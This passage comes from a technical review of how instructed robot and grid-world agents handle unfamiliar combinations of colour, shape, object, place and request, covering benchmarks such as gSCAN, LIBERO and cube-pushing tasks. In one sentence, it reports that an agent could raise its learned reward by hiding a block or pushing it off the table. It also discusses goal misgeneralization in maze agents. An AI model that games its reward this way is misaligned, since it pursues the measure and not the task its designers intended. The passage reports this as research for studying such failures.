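| A size-2 circle called "small" | 35.0 | 33.2 | 99.0 |
| Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5 | 86.0 | 99.98 |
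| "Cautiously", after one example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulling "while spinning" | 22.7 | 11.8 | 22.2 |

GECA's gain on red squares is weak evidence of the network's own ability to combine colour and shape, because the method can turn "red circle" into "red square", which adds the missing combination to the training data. The transformer was trained without such added examples, so its results show that a general-purpose network can learn to combine colour and shape almost perfectly in this setting.

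The transformer needed a lot of data to do so. On most of the tests, its performance began to drop sharply when Qiu and colleagues used less than about 40 per cent of the 360,000 training examples. When they removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the world, it needed more than 80 per cent of the remaining examples. They suggest that with fewer attribute values, there were fewer combinations from which to learn the general pattern.

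### Choosing the wrong object or taking the wrong route

A network can fail a gSCAN test by choosing the wrong object or by choosing the right one and moving incorrectly. To tell these apart, Ruis and colleagues checked which grid cell received the most attention while the standard network produced its moves. When only the layout was new, that cell contained the target in 94 per cent of episodes. Among the errors on yellow squares, it contained the target in only 0.08 per cent, so the network had almost always picked out something else. Among the errors on red squares, the figure was 47 per cent, so wrong movements may account for many of those failures.

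The results also depended on the wording. When the command used "the red square", the standard network succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, about half the rate of an agent that chose an object at random and walked to it correctly. When the command used only "the square", the network succeeded 52.9 per cent of the time, close to the chance rate of 50 per cent. Mentioning the colour made success less likely, although it should have made the target easier to identify. One would expect this if the network responded to "red" by choosing red circles and cylinders, its familiar red targets. The score can't confirm this, because it doesn't show which object the network chose.

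Failures on the south-west test have a different explanation. Training included targets in every other direction, so "south" and "west" were both familiar. The standard network usually attended to the correct cell but walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. Qiu and colleagues' transformer ended in the correct column 33 per cent of the time and in the correct row 45 per cent, but never in both. The difficulty seems to be mostly in combining moves in a new way, not in reading the goal.

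Adverbs produced another pattern. The transformer stopped at the correct object in 88 per cent of the commands to pull something while spinning, but completed the whole sequence correctly in only 22 per cent. Scoring only the object would have counted most of these episodes as successes, while scoring only exact matches would have hidden how often the agent found the target.

### Distractors that make both words necessary

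Wu, Kreiss and colleagues pointed out in *ReaSCAN*, a 2021 benchmark, that many gSCAN tests are easier than they look. In the yellow-square test, the network needed both colour and shape to identify the target in only 62.7 per cent of cases. Colour alone was enough in another 25.2 per cent, shape alone in 10.6 per cent, and either one in 1.4 per cent. The proportions for red squares were similar.

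This criticism applies more to middling scores than to the transformer's 99.9 per cent. Even with perfect movement, a network that used only colour could be certain of the target in about 27 per cent of the yellow-square cases. In the rest it would have to guess among at least two candidates, so it could not average more than about 63 per cent. The standard network's 55 per cent is below that limit and could come from colour alone, but the transformer's score requires both attributes.

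Wu and colleagues wrote longer commands, such as one for an object in the same column as a blue cylinder and the same row as a small red circle. They added distractors that each fit a predictable misreading of the command. One might fit if the network swapped the descriptions of two objects, and another if it ignored one of the two clauses. When the network chooses a distractor, researchers can therefore tell which part of the command it misread.

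The choice of distractors greatly affected scores even when the test contained no held-out combinations. On the most complex type of command, the standard gSCAN network scored 90 per cent with random distractors and 53 per cent with targeted ones. A graph network, which represents objects and their relations explicitly, scored 98 and 97 per cent. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that methods which solved gSCAN's simpler attribute tests were ineffective on similar tests in ReaSCAN.

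Qiu and colleagues found the same thing when they added spatial relations to gSCAN, as in "a blue square north of a red circle", with distractors that made the relation necessary. Their transformer scored 95 per cent on familiar combinations. On two tests whose original versions had looked solved, it scored 64 per cent when a red square was the target or the landmark for the first time, and 50 per cent when the command called a yellow square by its colour for the first time.

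No version of the network did well on every test, and a change that helped with one kind of new combination could hurt another. Removing the two-way attention between command and grid raised the score for targets south-west of their landmark from 50 to 87 per cent, but lowered the yellow-square score from 50 to 11 per cent.

### Matching each word to one attribute

Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, designed the goal encoder to combine attributes. Their agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid containing balls, boxes and keys in six colours. Training left out one object type in each colour, such as the red ball and the blue key. The grid data listed colour and object type separately.

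Their module compares each word of the instruction with each attribute of the object in a cell. It gives the cell the score

S(cell) = σ(α m_colour + β) × σ(α m_type + β),

where m measures how well an attribute matches the words, α and β are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two parts means that both have to match. If a match is worth 0.9 and a mismatch 0.1, the red ball scores 0.81 in response to "red ball", while a red box scores 0.09. A penalty on unnecessary links between words and attributes makes it harder for "ball" to become associated with, say, blue. A separate planning network then finds a route to the cell with the high score.

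Spilsbury and Ilin compared this module with alternatives, including FiLM, which uses the instruction to rescale visual features. In the table, a score of 1 means the network marked exactly the correct cells, and 0 means it gave them no weight.

| Goal-identification network | Familiar combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Link penalty, attributes mixed | 0.974 | 0.069 |
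| Attributes separate, no link penalty | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Attributes separate, with link penalty | 0.951 | 0.951 |

All five networks received the same disentangled input, but two of them almost completely failed to identify new combinations. Keeping the attributes separate while comparing them with the words made the largest difference, and the penalty removed the remaining gap. With 50 demonstrations per goal, the full agent performed about as well as the comparison networks did at their best, which typically took about 2,500.

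Disentangled inputs are therefore not sufficient, and Hill and colleagues' success with pixels suggests they are not necessary either when training is varied enough. The module itself depends on the strong assumptions that the agent sees the whole grid, each cell comes with a clean list of attributes, and the goal is always a single object.

### Pretrained text encoders

Later instructed agents, including many robot policies, use large pretrained models to process their instructions. Lin and colleagues made an early comparison of such models by replacing only their agent's text encoder. They tried CLIP, trained on images paired with captions, and BERT, trained on text alone, and kept both fixed while the agent trained.

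The CLIP agent mastered the held-out combinations after about 73,000 episodes, compared with 95,000 for the original agent, whose input had a separate unit for each colour and shape. After 200,000 episodes, the BERT agent scored 8.5, just short of the target of 9. CLIP's codes for the instructions varied along one direction for colour and another for shape, while BERT's overlapped heavily. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training on images.

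So pretraining on language did not by itself make recombination easier. An orderly code was not the whole explanation either, since a text encoder trained from scratch also started with clearly separate codes for its words but needed 186,000 episodes.

The CLIP agent also averaged 6.9 points when the instructions used five colours absent from the agent's training, such as cyan and purple. The agent had to extrapolate to these colours, but CLIP's pretraining data probably included both the colours and the words for them.

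### When colour and shape never separate

In all of these experiments, training gave at least some evidence that attributes can vary independently. In the extreme case, training never separates them. The best-known example is Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which learned to reach a yellow line and then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

That agent received no goal input. Its reward fixed the goal during training. When the line shape and the yellow color appeared on separate objects, nobody told the agent which to pursue, so its choice of the gem was not a failure to follow an instruction.

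The preference for colour is not a general rule either. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the training in a simplified maze and found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The seed determines, among other things, the network's starting weights. In 2026, Brown and Young's maze agents more often followed shape.

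An instructed agent trained only on blue boxes and red balls would face the same ambiguity. Asked for a blue ball, one agent might go to a blue box and another, trained with a different seed, to a red ball. The gSCAN results for yellow squares hint at a similar sensitivity to the seed. The standard network averaged 55 per cent over three training runs with the same data and architecture, and the standard deviation was 39 points. Testing only one trained agent could have made the method look nearly perfect or very poor.

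## Agents given goal states or goal images of several objects

Unlike an instruction such as "find the blue ball", which names the relevant object, a photograph of a finished arrangement shows every object, so the agent has to match the objects in front of it to those in the picture. Most studies of such agents use a simulated robot arm that pushes cubes or pucks around a table, with the goal given as either an image or a list of target coordinates.

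### One vector for the whole picture

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair et al., 2018) uses the simplest design, which encodes the whole goal image as a single vector and rewards the agent for bringing its encoded observation close to that vector. Encoder errors already cause problems in this design, and goal images with several objects add to them.

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) compared a single-vector agent with agents that represent each object separately. Two cameras filmed the table, and a β-VAE turned each image into 256 numbers. The single-vector agent slowly learned to push one cube into place, but it learned nothing when there were two or more.

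This failure may have occurred because the vector lost the positions of the individual cubes, or because it mixed them in a way that the policy could not separate. The reward does not explain the failure, because every agent in the comparison was rewarded according to the true distances between the cubes and their targets. The length of the representation does not explain it either, since the object-based one had only 240 numbers per image.

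Part of the problem remains even when an agent has the exact position of every object. Haramati and colleagues also gave an ordinary network the exact coordinates of every cube and target in a single list, and it did much worse than networks that process each cube separately. In *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* by Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang (2021), a standard algorithm with exact coordinates pursued the whole arrangement at once and learned only to move the arm to its target. A network that reads such a list has to learn which target belongs to which cube, and what it learns about pushing one cube doesn't automatically carry over to another.

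These agents performed poorly on the kinds of goals they had trained on, so testing them on new combinations would have revealed little about them.

### Cutting the goal code into segments

*Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the single vector but divides it into G segments of equal length. It replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of L vectors shared by all segments, so the goal becomes a sequence of G entry numbers. With L = 256 and G = 2, a goal could be (17, 203), and the codebook can represent 65,536 different goals.

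The agent's current view goes through the same steps, and the agent's reward is the fraction of segments that match. If one segment stood for colour and the other for shape, the agent would earn half as much for a blue box as for the requested blue ball.

The code is factored but not necessarily disentangled, because nothing forces the segments to represent real attributes. In a demonstration with coloured handwritten digits, one segment mostly captured the digit's shape and the other its colour. With images of a real robot arm, changing one of eight segments turned a lamp orange, and changing another made the arm point left. Some of the resulting pictures combined features that had never appeared together in training. This is encouraging evidence about what a decoder can draw, but it doesn't show what an agent would pursue.

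Snapping to the nearest codebook entry can erase a small encoder error but turn a larger one into a complete substitution. Suppose the codebook has an entry at 0 for squares and one at 1 for ellipses. If the encoder places an unfamiliar square at 0.3, snapping corrects the code to 0. If the encoder places it at 0.6, snapping moves the code to 1, so the goal becomes an ellipse and the agent earns the full reward for delivering one.

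Islam and colleagues introduce their method with a robot that must pick up a red apple or a green pear, but none of their agents had a goal of that kind. Their clearest test of unseen goals used a spiral maze on a 6 × 6 grid, where each goal was a position. The agent trained on 8 or 16 positions and then had to reach four others. The learning curves show that it needed fewer steps to reach all four with discrete codes than with continuous ones.

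This test doesn't involve any of the four kinds of recombination. A position could count as a new pairing of a familiar row with a familiar column, but the design didn't control for that. The encoder had trained on images from a random walk that covered most of the maze, so the test positions were new to the agent only as goals.

The two agents also received different bonus rewards. One bonus was the fraction of matching segments, and the other was based on the angle between the continuous codes. Islam and colleagues attribute the faster learning with 16 segments to a more informative bonus, so the benefit on new positions could come partly from better exploration during training rather than from recombining codes.

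The number of segments mattered on harder tasks too. In a maze where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, an existing method scored 0.93 (± 0.06). Adding discrete goals with 16 segments raised this to 0.96 (± 0.01), while 8 segments lowered it to 0.70 (± 0.16). On a task where a simulated arm moved a puck, 8 or 16 segments sped up learning, but 4 segments failed.

### What the theorem about discrete goals covers

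The theorem in the same paper is narrower than the abstract's claim of a lower bound on the expected return for "out-of-distribution goals". Such a bound would be valuable for held-out combinations.

Let φ(g) be the total reward that the trained agent can expect when its goal is g, and let q(g) be the discrete version of that goal. For n training goals g₁ to gₙ, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

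E[φ(q(g))] ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(q(gᵢ)) − c√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where the expectation on the left is over goals drawn from a distribution ρ. In words, the average return over ρ can't fall far below the average return on the training goals. For continuous goals, the bound subtracts a further term, which measures how much better the agent does on its training goals than on similar goals with the same discrete code. That term shrinks to zero as n grows.

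The proof groups the goals that share a code and compares each group's share of the training goals with its probability under ρ. The inequality relating the two applies to counts from independent draws, so the training goals must come from ρ. An "unseen" goal is then just another draw from the same distribution. If ρ never produces a blue ball, the agent's behaviour towards blue balls has no effect on either side of the bound.

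The guarantee is weak when there are few training goals, even for new draws. The constant c includes the square root of the number of codes. With 36 codes, 16 training goals and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is about four times the largest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound concerns φ(q(g)), the return for achieving the code, not φ(g), the return for achieving the original goal. If a blue ball and a blue box shared a code, an agent that always fetched the box could earn the maximum return for that code. The theorem would hold even though the agent was substituting the box for the ball.

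### One object at a time

Another approach is to pursue a goal arrangement one object at a time. SMORL (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) divides the goal image into objects and selects one. It rewards the agent only for moving the matching object in the scene to the position shown, then selects another. With three objects and ten places, there are 720 arrangements but only 30 single-object goals, so an agent can practise every part of an arrangement it has never seen as a whole.

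SMORL's method of handling objects one at a time depends on the objects staying out of each other's way. Haramati and colleagues built their own version of SMORL and gave it exact object positions. It placed all three cubes in 93 per cent of episodes when the targets were scattered at random, but in only 72 per cent when the targets were side by side. An agent that considered all the cubes together succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes with side-by-side targets. Adjacent targets were rare in training but not excluded, so this comparison tests unusual arrangements rather than held-out ones.

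Zadaianchuk and colleagues try to keep the one-at-a-time approach and remove the interference. Their agent, SRICS, first watches the results of random actions and learns a graph of which objects affect which. It then trains on the reward

−(distance of object i from its target) + α(selectivity − 1).

While object i is still away from its target, its selectivity is its own movement divided by the total movement of all objects, excluding those the agent needs to use, such as the arm. If a puck moves 4 cm and the arm nudges another puck by 1 cm, the selectivity is 4/5, so the second term gives the agent a penalty of 0.2α. The agent also follows the graph in ordering its work. It arranges the pucks first and moves the arm to its own target last, because the arm would otherwise have to leave that target to push a puck. Removing either feature made the final arrangements markedly worse.

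In a test from the same paper, each set of three objects was drawn from a pool of four. The agent trained on three of the four possible sets, then arranged the held-out set about as accurately as an agent in the ordinary three-object task.

This is a mild test of familiar objects in a new scene. If the held-out set is A, B and C, training still includes each pair of these objects alongside D. The agent also received exact, labeled coordinates for each object and pursued one object at a time. It therefore had little opportunity to learn to depend on a particular set of three.

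A harder test comes from work on models that only predict what will happen. Zhao and colleagues drew scenes of five objects from a library of 20, which allows 15,504 different sets, and trained models on 100 of them. They scored predictions five steps ahead by how highly the model ranked the true outcome, where 100 means it always ranked first. Their slot-based model, which learns to bind each action to the object it moves, scored 98 on training sets and 75 on new ones. A slot-based model without such binding fell from 100 to 32, apparently because it had memorised which action went with which slot in each familiar set.

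### Comparing every object with every goal

Adjacent targets are difficult for SMORL because the right way to push one cube depends on where the others are. A policy that takes all the cubes as input can account for this, but a long list of coordinates turned out to be a poor way to represent them. *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a set in which each member contains one object's state, that object's goal and the robot's state.

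One way to process such a set is an architecture called Deep Sets, which computes

action = ρ(Σᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is one member of the set, and f and ρ are neural networks. (This ρ is unrelated to the distribution in the theorem.) Because f is the same for every member, what it learns about pushing one cube applies to all of them. The sum also has the same size for three cubes as for six. Its weakness is that f sees one object at a time, so information about a cube that blocks another can pass only through the sum. Self-attention, the mechanism in transformers, removes this restriction by letting every member draw information from every other.

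Either way, someone has to pair each object with its goal beforehand. This is trivial with labelled coordinates but not with two photographs, since a cube may be visible in one and hidden in the other. Haramati and colleagues used the network to do the pairing instead.

The encoder, Deep Latent Particles, learned from 600,000 unlabelled images of random arm movements to describe each image with 24 "particles" of ten numbers each. Two of the numbers give position, two give width and height, one gives depth, one gives transparency, and four describe appearance. A particle therefore separates an object's position from its appearance by design, but colour and shape share the same four numbers.

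The policy is a transformer that processes the particles in four steps:

1. The particles from the current view exchange information, so the code for a cube can reflect what stands next to it.
2. Each of these particles looks up the particles in the goal image and takes a weighted average of what they contain.
3. The particles from the current view exchange information again.
4. The network pools them into a single vector, from which it computes a movement of the gripper.

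The second step matches objects to goals. Each cube in the scene distributes its attention over the goal particles, using the same softmax formula that slot attention uses to share out image patches. Suppose a red cube scores 4 with the red cube in the goal image and 0 with a green and a blue one. It then takes about 96 per cent of its information from the red cube in the goal image. If the three goal positions along the table are 0, 10 and 20 cm, the weighted average is 0.5 cm, close to the red cube's target. If the red match scores only 1, the average moves to 6.4 cm, where no cube belongs. Such blending could occur even if the encoder located every cube correctly. A trained network has several such lookups and further layers, so it need not fail in this way.

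Like the matching score for coloured shapes, this lookup can work for a kind of object the agent has never moved, as long as the object's codes in the two photographs are similar.

This agent, working from images, placed all three cubes (red, green and blue) in 92 per cent of episodes on its training task. Its advantage over SMORL was clearest in a task with a corridor only wide enough for one cube, where the agent had to first push in the cube that belonged at the far end. The agent did much better on this task using images than SMORL did using exact positions.

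### From three cubes to twelve

The researchers then trained the agent with three cubes in colours drawn from a set of six, and tested it with one to six cubes. They also trained agents with one or two cubes for comparison. The last three columns of the table give the average final distance, in the simulator's units, between the worst-placed cube and its target.

| Cubes in the test | All cubes in place (trained on 3) | Share of cubes in place (trained on 3) | Largest distance, trained on 3 | Largest distance, trained on 2 | Largest distance, trained on 1 |
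|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 94.2% | 0.034 | 0.091 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% | 0.051 | 0.149 | 0.311 |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% | 0.068 | 0.276 | 0.320 |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.328 |

The success rate in the first column falls from 84 to 40 per cent partly because the agent has more cubes to place. If it still placed each cube 94.2 per cent of the time and the outcomes were independent, it would place all six in about 70 per cent of episodes. The rest of the fall occurs because the agent places individual cubes less reliably.

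An agent with the same architecture, trained with only one cube, could not handle two. Haramati and colleagues suggest that training with three cubes provides many more situations in which one cube gets in another's way. A network that can accept any number of objects still has to learn from examples how they interact.

These tests use more objects than training did. The three training cubes could have any of the six colours and were placed at random, so training excluded no pairing of colours or of colour with position. The encoder had also trained on scenes with six cubes, so the larger number of cubes was new only to the policy.

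A theorem in the paper gives some reason to expect a gradual decline. It assumes that the true value of an action is an average over the objects, each of which contributes an attention-weighted average over the others. Suppose the network's estimate is within ε of the true value for every state with up to M objects, and its attention weights are within δ. With M + k objects, the error is then at most

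3ε + (3(M + k) + 2)δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The theorem holds only for k up to M − 1, so training with three cubes extends it to five.

The experiments used γ = 0.98. With five cubes, the second term is 850δ, while the largest possible value of an action is 50. The attention weights would have to be accurate to about 0.006 to keep that term below a tenth of the maximum. Average return fell roughly linearly as the number of cubes rose, as the theorem would suggest, but a handful of points can't establish much.

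More importantly for new combinations of attributes, the theorem assumes that the network is accurate for *every* state with up to M objects. If training had never included a red cube on the right, the theorem would still assume, rather than prove, that the network is accurate in that state.

In one demonstration by Haramati and colleagues, an agent trained with one red, one green and one blue cube received a goal image showing one cube of each colour, while the table held four of each. The goal image was therefore of a familiar kind, and only the crowded scene was new. The agent gathered the cubes of each colour around the matching target. It could do this because the lookup doesn't require one-to-one pairs, so all four red cubes can be matched to the same red goal. The paper shows the result as a sequence of pictures and reports no success rate, so it is evidence that the agent can sort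 twelve cubes but not that it does so reliably.

### Failures that begin in the encoder

With one cube, an agent using slot attention instead of particles did as well as the particle-based agent, but with two cubes its success rate was about zero. The slot model often put both cubes into one slot, and the agent learned to push both cubes towards the midpoint between their two targets.

This is an almost pure case of blending, and it happened on goals that the agent had practised throughout training. Haramati and colleagues suggest that it was the best the agent could do when it could infer only one location for two cubes. They avoided the problem with particles by using many of them and limiting each to four numbers for appearance, too few to describe two cubes. The label "object-centric" can mislead, since the slots in this experiment often failed to separate the objects at all.

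New colours caused a different error. When a cube's colour was absent from the encoder's own training data, the encoder reconstructed the cube in the nearest colour it had been trained on, turning orange into yellow, brown into green and pink into purple. If the encoder shows two cubes in a scene as the same colour, the agent can't tell which should go where. Shading can also make the encoder assign different colours to the same cube in the goal image and on the table.

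Success on three cubes fell from 92 per cent to 55 per cent with colours that neither the encoder nor the policy had been trained on. It fell further, to 38 per cent, with colours that the encoder had been trained on but the policy had not. The researchers' explanation is that the particular mix of colours in a scene matters more than how well the encoder recognises each one.

Both conditions require extrapolation, as do the paper's tests with new shapes and weights. The agent's success rate hardly changed with star-shaped blocks (90 per cent), because the encoder represented them as cubes and they moved much like cubes. It fell to 3 per cent with blocks twice as long and twice as wide.

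The encoder has even more influence when it also supplies the reward. In one version, the reward depended on the distance between each particle in the current view and the goal particle most similar in appearance, and on the same distance from each goal particle to its closest match in the current view. Success fell from 97 to 77 per cent with two cubes and from 92 to 58 per cent with three. The researchers attribute this to noise and to cubes hiding one another. They also had to add a penalty for particles without a match, because the agent could otherwise raise its reward by hiding a block or pushing it off the table.

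SMORL with an image-based reward succeeded 84 per cent of the time with two cubes and 51 per cent with three. Each method had three training runs, with a spread of up to nine points, so the difference on three cubes is too small to rank the two approaches.

### Mixed gains in later comparisons

More recent comparisons of object-centric and ordinary representations in robot control have had less consistent results. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, trained a simulated arm to imitate 2,000 demonstrations of each task. One policy received slots from SAVi, a version of slot attention for video. Others received the output of R3M, a vision network pretrained for robotics, or DINO, a general-purpose one. The table gives success rates for pushing a red cube to a target.

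| Test condition | Slots (SAVi) | R3M | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 69% | 88% | 0% |
| New colours for the other objects | 55% | 26% | 0% |
| New background colours | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| New sizes for the other objects | 56% | 76% | 0% |

Slots helped a great deal when the surrounding objects changed colour. In the other conditions R3M stayed ahead, and with new sizes the slot policy lost 13 points while R3M lost 12. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that the object-centric policy's performance consistently drops less. On a second task, lifting the cube to a set position, only the slot policy ever succeeded, in 56 per cent of attempts. On a third, placing the cube in a bin, every policy failed.

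Unlike the other two encoders, the slot encoder was trained on images from these tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slots. The policies were also not goal-conditioned. The target was always the red cube, so the experiment tests whether slots help an agent ignore irrelevant changes, not whether they help it pursue a new goal.

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, studied agents that plan towards a goal. Each agent has a world model, a network that predicts how its encoding of the scene will change after an action. The agent uses these predictions to choose actions. In the main task, it pushes a T-shaped block into place.

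Planning improved as the slots separated the objects more cleanly, with a correlation of 0.96 between success and a standard measure of separation. The researchers obtained slots of different quality by stopping the encoder's training at different points, so the better slots also came from encoders that had trained longer. On a second task, moving cubes in 3D, the improvement levelled off early.

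Well-separated slots were not strictly necessary either. A planner that had them reached 84.7 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for one with poorly separated slots. The second planner reached 85.3 per cent after the researchers added information about the robot's own position and trained the model to predict hidden slots from visible ones.

When the appearance of objects changed, the slot-based planner was the most robust. A planner without slots, which used pretrained features for each image patch, was nearly as robust. A third, which learned its vision from scratch and stored each image as one vector, collapsed. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretrained features account for much of the robustness. That fits the results on question answering, where slots had little advantage over dense features once the model reading them was large enough. The slots came from DINOv3 and the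 patches from the older DINOv2, so part of the small gap between the two pretrained planners could come from the newer network. All three planners failed when the objects changed shape.

### Combinations missing from the tests

The four kinds of recombination are new attribute pairs, familiar objects in new places, new sets of familiar objects, and larger numbers of objects. The table groups the main tests by the kind each one most resembles.

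| Study | What was new in the test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Goal positions in a maze | New positions, with no control over rows and columns |
| Haramati and colleagues | Targets side by side | Rare arrangements |
| Haramati and colleagues | Four to twelve cubes after training with three | More objects |
| Haramati and colleagues | Colours, shapes and weights | Extrapolation |
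| Zadaianchuk and colleagues | One set of three familiar objects | New set of objects |
| Zhao and colleagues | Many sets of five familiar objects | New sets of objects, prediction only |
| Chapin and colleagues | Colours and sizes of other objects, background | Extrapolation, with a fixed goal |
| Nazirjonov and colleagues | Appearance, background and shape | Extrapolation |

None of these experiments withheld a pairing of colour and shape, or kept an object out of a place and then asked the agent to put it there. The cube experiments could not test the second case, because they placed the cubes at random and every colour appeared everywhere on the table.

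A small change to the training goals would test whether the agent pursues unseen combinations. In training, the red cube's target could always lie in the left half of the table and the green cube's in the right, and the test would swap the two halves. The particles represent position and appearance separately, which should help. But the transformer combines the two in its first step, and on the training data "move red cubes left" would work nearly as well as "move the red cube to where the picture shows it". If the agent failed the test, a red cube on the left would suggest substitution, and one that stopped near the middle would suggest blending.

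## Robot policies asked for unfamiliar pairings of object, place and scene

The cube experiments could not show what an agent does when an object is in a place where it never appeared during training. Researchers have tested this on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model. They have also tested VLAs by changing the request while keeping the scene the same.

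Both tests use new pairings, either of the milk with its place or of the request with the scene. "The milk" names one familiar object, so the policy doesn't have to combine two attributes to identify it, as it would with "the blue ball". When an object has moved, the instruction may even match a training instruction word for word, and only the camera image differs.

### How fine-tuning ties a scene to a task

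A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. The network divides each camera image into patches and the instruction into pieces, and represents each patch and piece as a vector called a token. Developers add an output for arm movements and train the model on recordings from many robots. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of a smaller set of tasks, penalising differences between its movements and the demonstrator's.

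Operators usually collect demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that the image then gives the instruction away. If a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". With o for the image, l for the instruction and a for the action, they express this as

I(l; a | o) ≤ H(l | o).

The left-hand side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image provides. The right-hand side, which limits it, is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a scene comes with one instruction in 95 per cent of its demonstrations and another in the remaining 5 per cent, the limit is 0.29 bits. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, the limit is 3.3 bits.

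A low limit means that a policy can fit its demonstrations almost perfectly without using the instruction. It doesn't prove that a given policy ignores the instruction, and VLAs also have some knowledge of language from their earlier training.

### Policies that succeed without instructions

Two groups tested how much policies need their instructions by withholding them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks with four suites of ten tasks each. Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without any instructions, while Fang and colleagues took VLAs trained with instructions and removed them only for the test. With instructions, these policies all succeeded 85 to 99 per cent of the time on every suite. The table gives their percentage success rates without instructions.

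| LIBERO suite | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 68.2 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.2 | 26.8 | 56.6 |
| Long | 86.0 | 85.0 | 15.6 | 71.6 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 10.2 |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share the same scene, so the image does not show which one to do. Three of the four policies scored about 10 per cent, the score a policy would get by always doing the same task. In the other suites, a high score is poor evidence that a policy follows instructions.

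The same was true of 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, where Lian and colleagues' policy succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time without instructions and 47.8 per cent with them. They also trained policies on varied recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from those recordings. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded there, although it had fitted its training data reasonably well. A comparable policy with instructions succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time, so VLAs trained on such data do not simply ignore their instructions.

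Their remedy, also called LangForce, adds a term to the training objective that favours actions from which the instruction could be inferred. It raised success in SimplerEnv to 66.5 per cent. That test was not designed to hold out pairings of request and scene, so the gain is weak evidence that the method helps with new pairings.

### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test such pairings. It keeps the LIBERO layouts but gives the robot a different feasible task in each. One suite has 15 tasks that mostly involve objects from the background of the training scenes. A second has 10 tasks with a different target object, and a third has 10 multi-step tasks. The fourth has 15 tasks with objects absent from fine-tuning, so it tests extrapolation.

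Each policy had 50 trials per task. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task. They also recorded whether the policy completed the requested task and whether it completed the original one. The table shows percentages averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched scene's training object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
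|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The two contact rates add up to 108 per cent for π0 on the first suite, because a gripper may touch both objects in one trial. Leaving out the suite with unfamiliar objects changes little. The averages for π0.5 become 34 per cent for the requested object and 63 per cent for the training object.

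The last column is the best evidence of substitution. π0.5 carried out the entire original task in 61 per cent of trials, although the instruction asked for something else. Confusion is a less likely explanation for that than for bumping into the wrong object.

To test whether the training object was attracting the arm, the researchers removed it from the scenes of the first suite and repeated the requests. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent, and success rose from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent. Some of the extra contact may come from having fewer objects to touch. The rise in success is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that the policies had the skill for many tasks that they failed in the full scene. Even without the training object, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9 per cent of trials.

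The response to a request can also depend heavily on the layout. Zhang and colleagues later ran π0.5 on this benchmark and recorded which object the gripper closed on first. Five tasks gave the same instruction, "pick up the cookie box and place it on the plate". The arm went to the cookie box in 4 per cent of trials in one layout and 100 per cent in another.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and, in most scenes, a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. The alternatives were therefore rare in training but not held out. In a scene with three identical cups in a row, most demonstrations took the middle cup. The policy went to the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, it went to the wrong can in only 1 of 30 trials.

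The policy made similar errors with sequences. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often placed the apple first when told to start with the banana. When told to move only the apple, it frequently added the banana as well.

### Familiar objects in new places

Zhang and colleagues took their main tests from LIBERO-PRO, another extension of the benchmark. They focused on five tasks from the Object suite, in which the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In training, each requested item always stood in one of two fixed positions, which they call its training place.

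In the position test, the requested item swaps places with another object and the instruction stays the same. Five of the six VLAs closed the gripper at the item's old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the item itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and to the item in 42.

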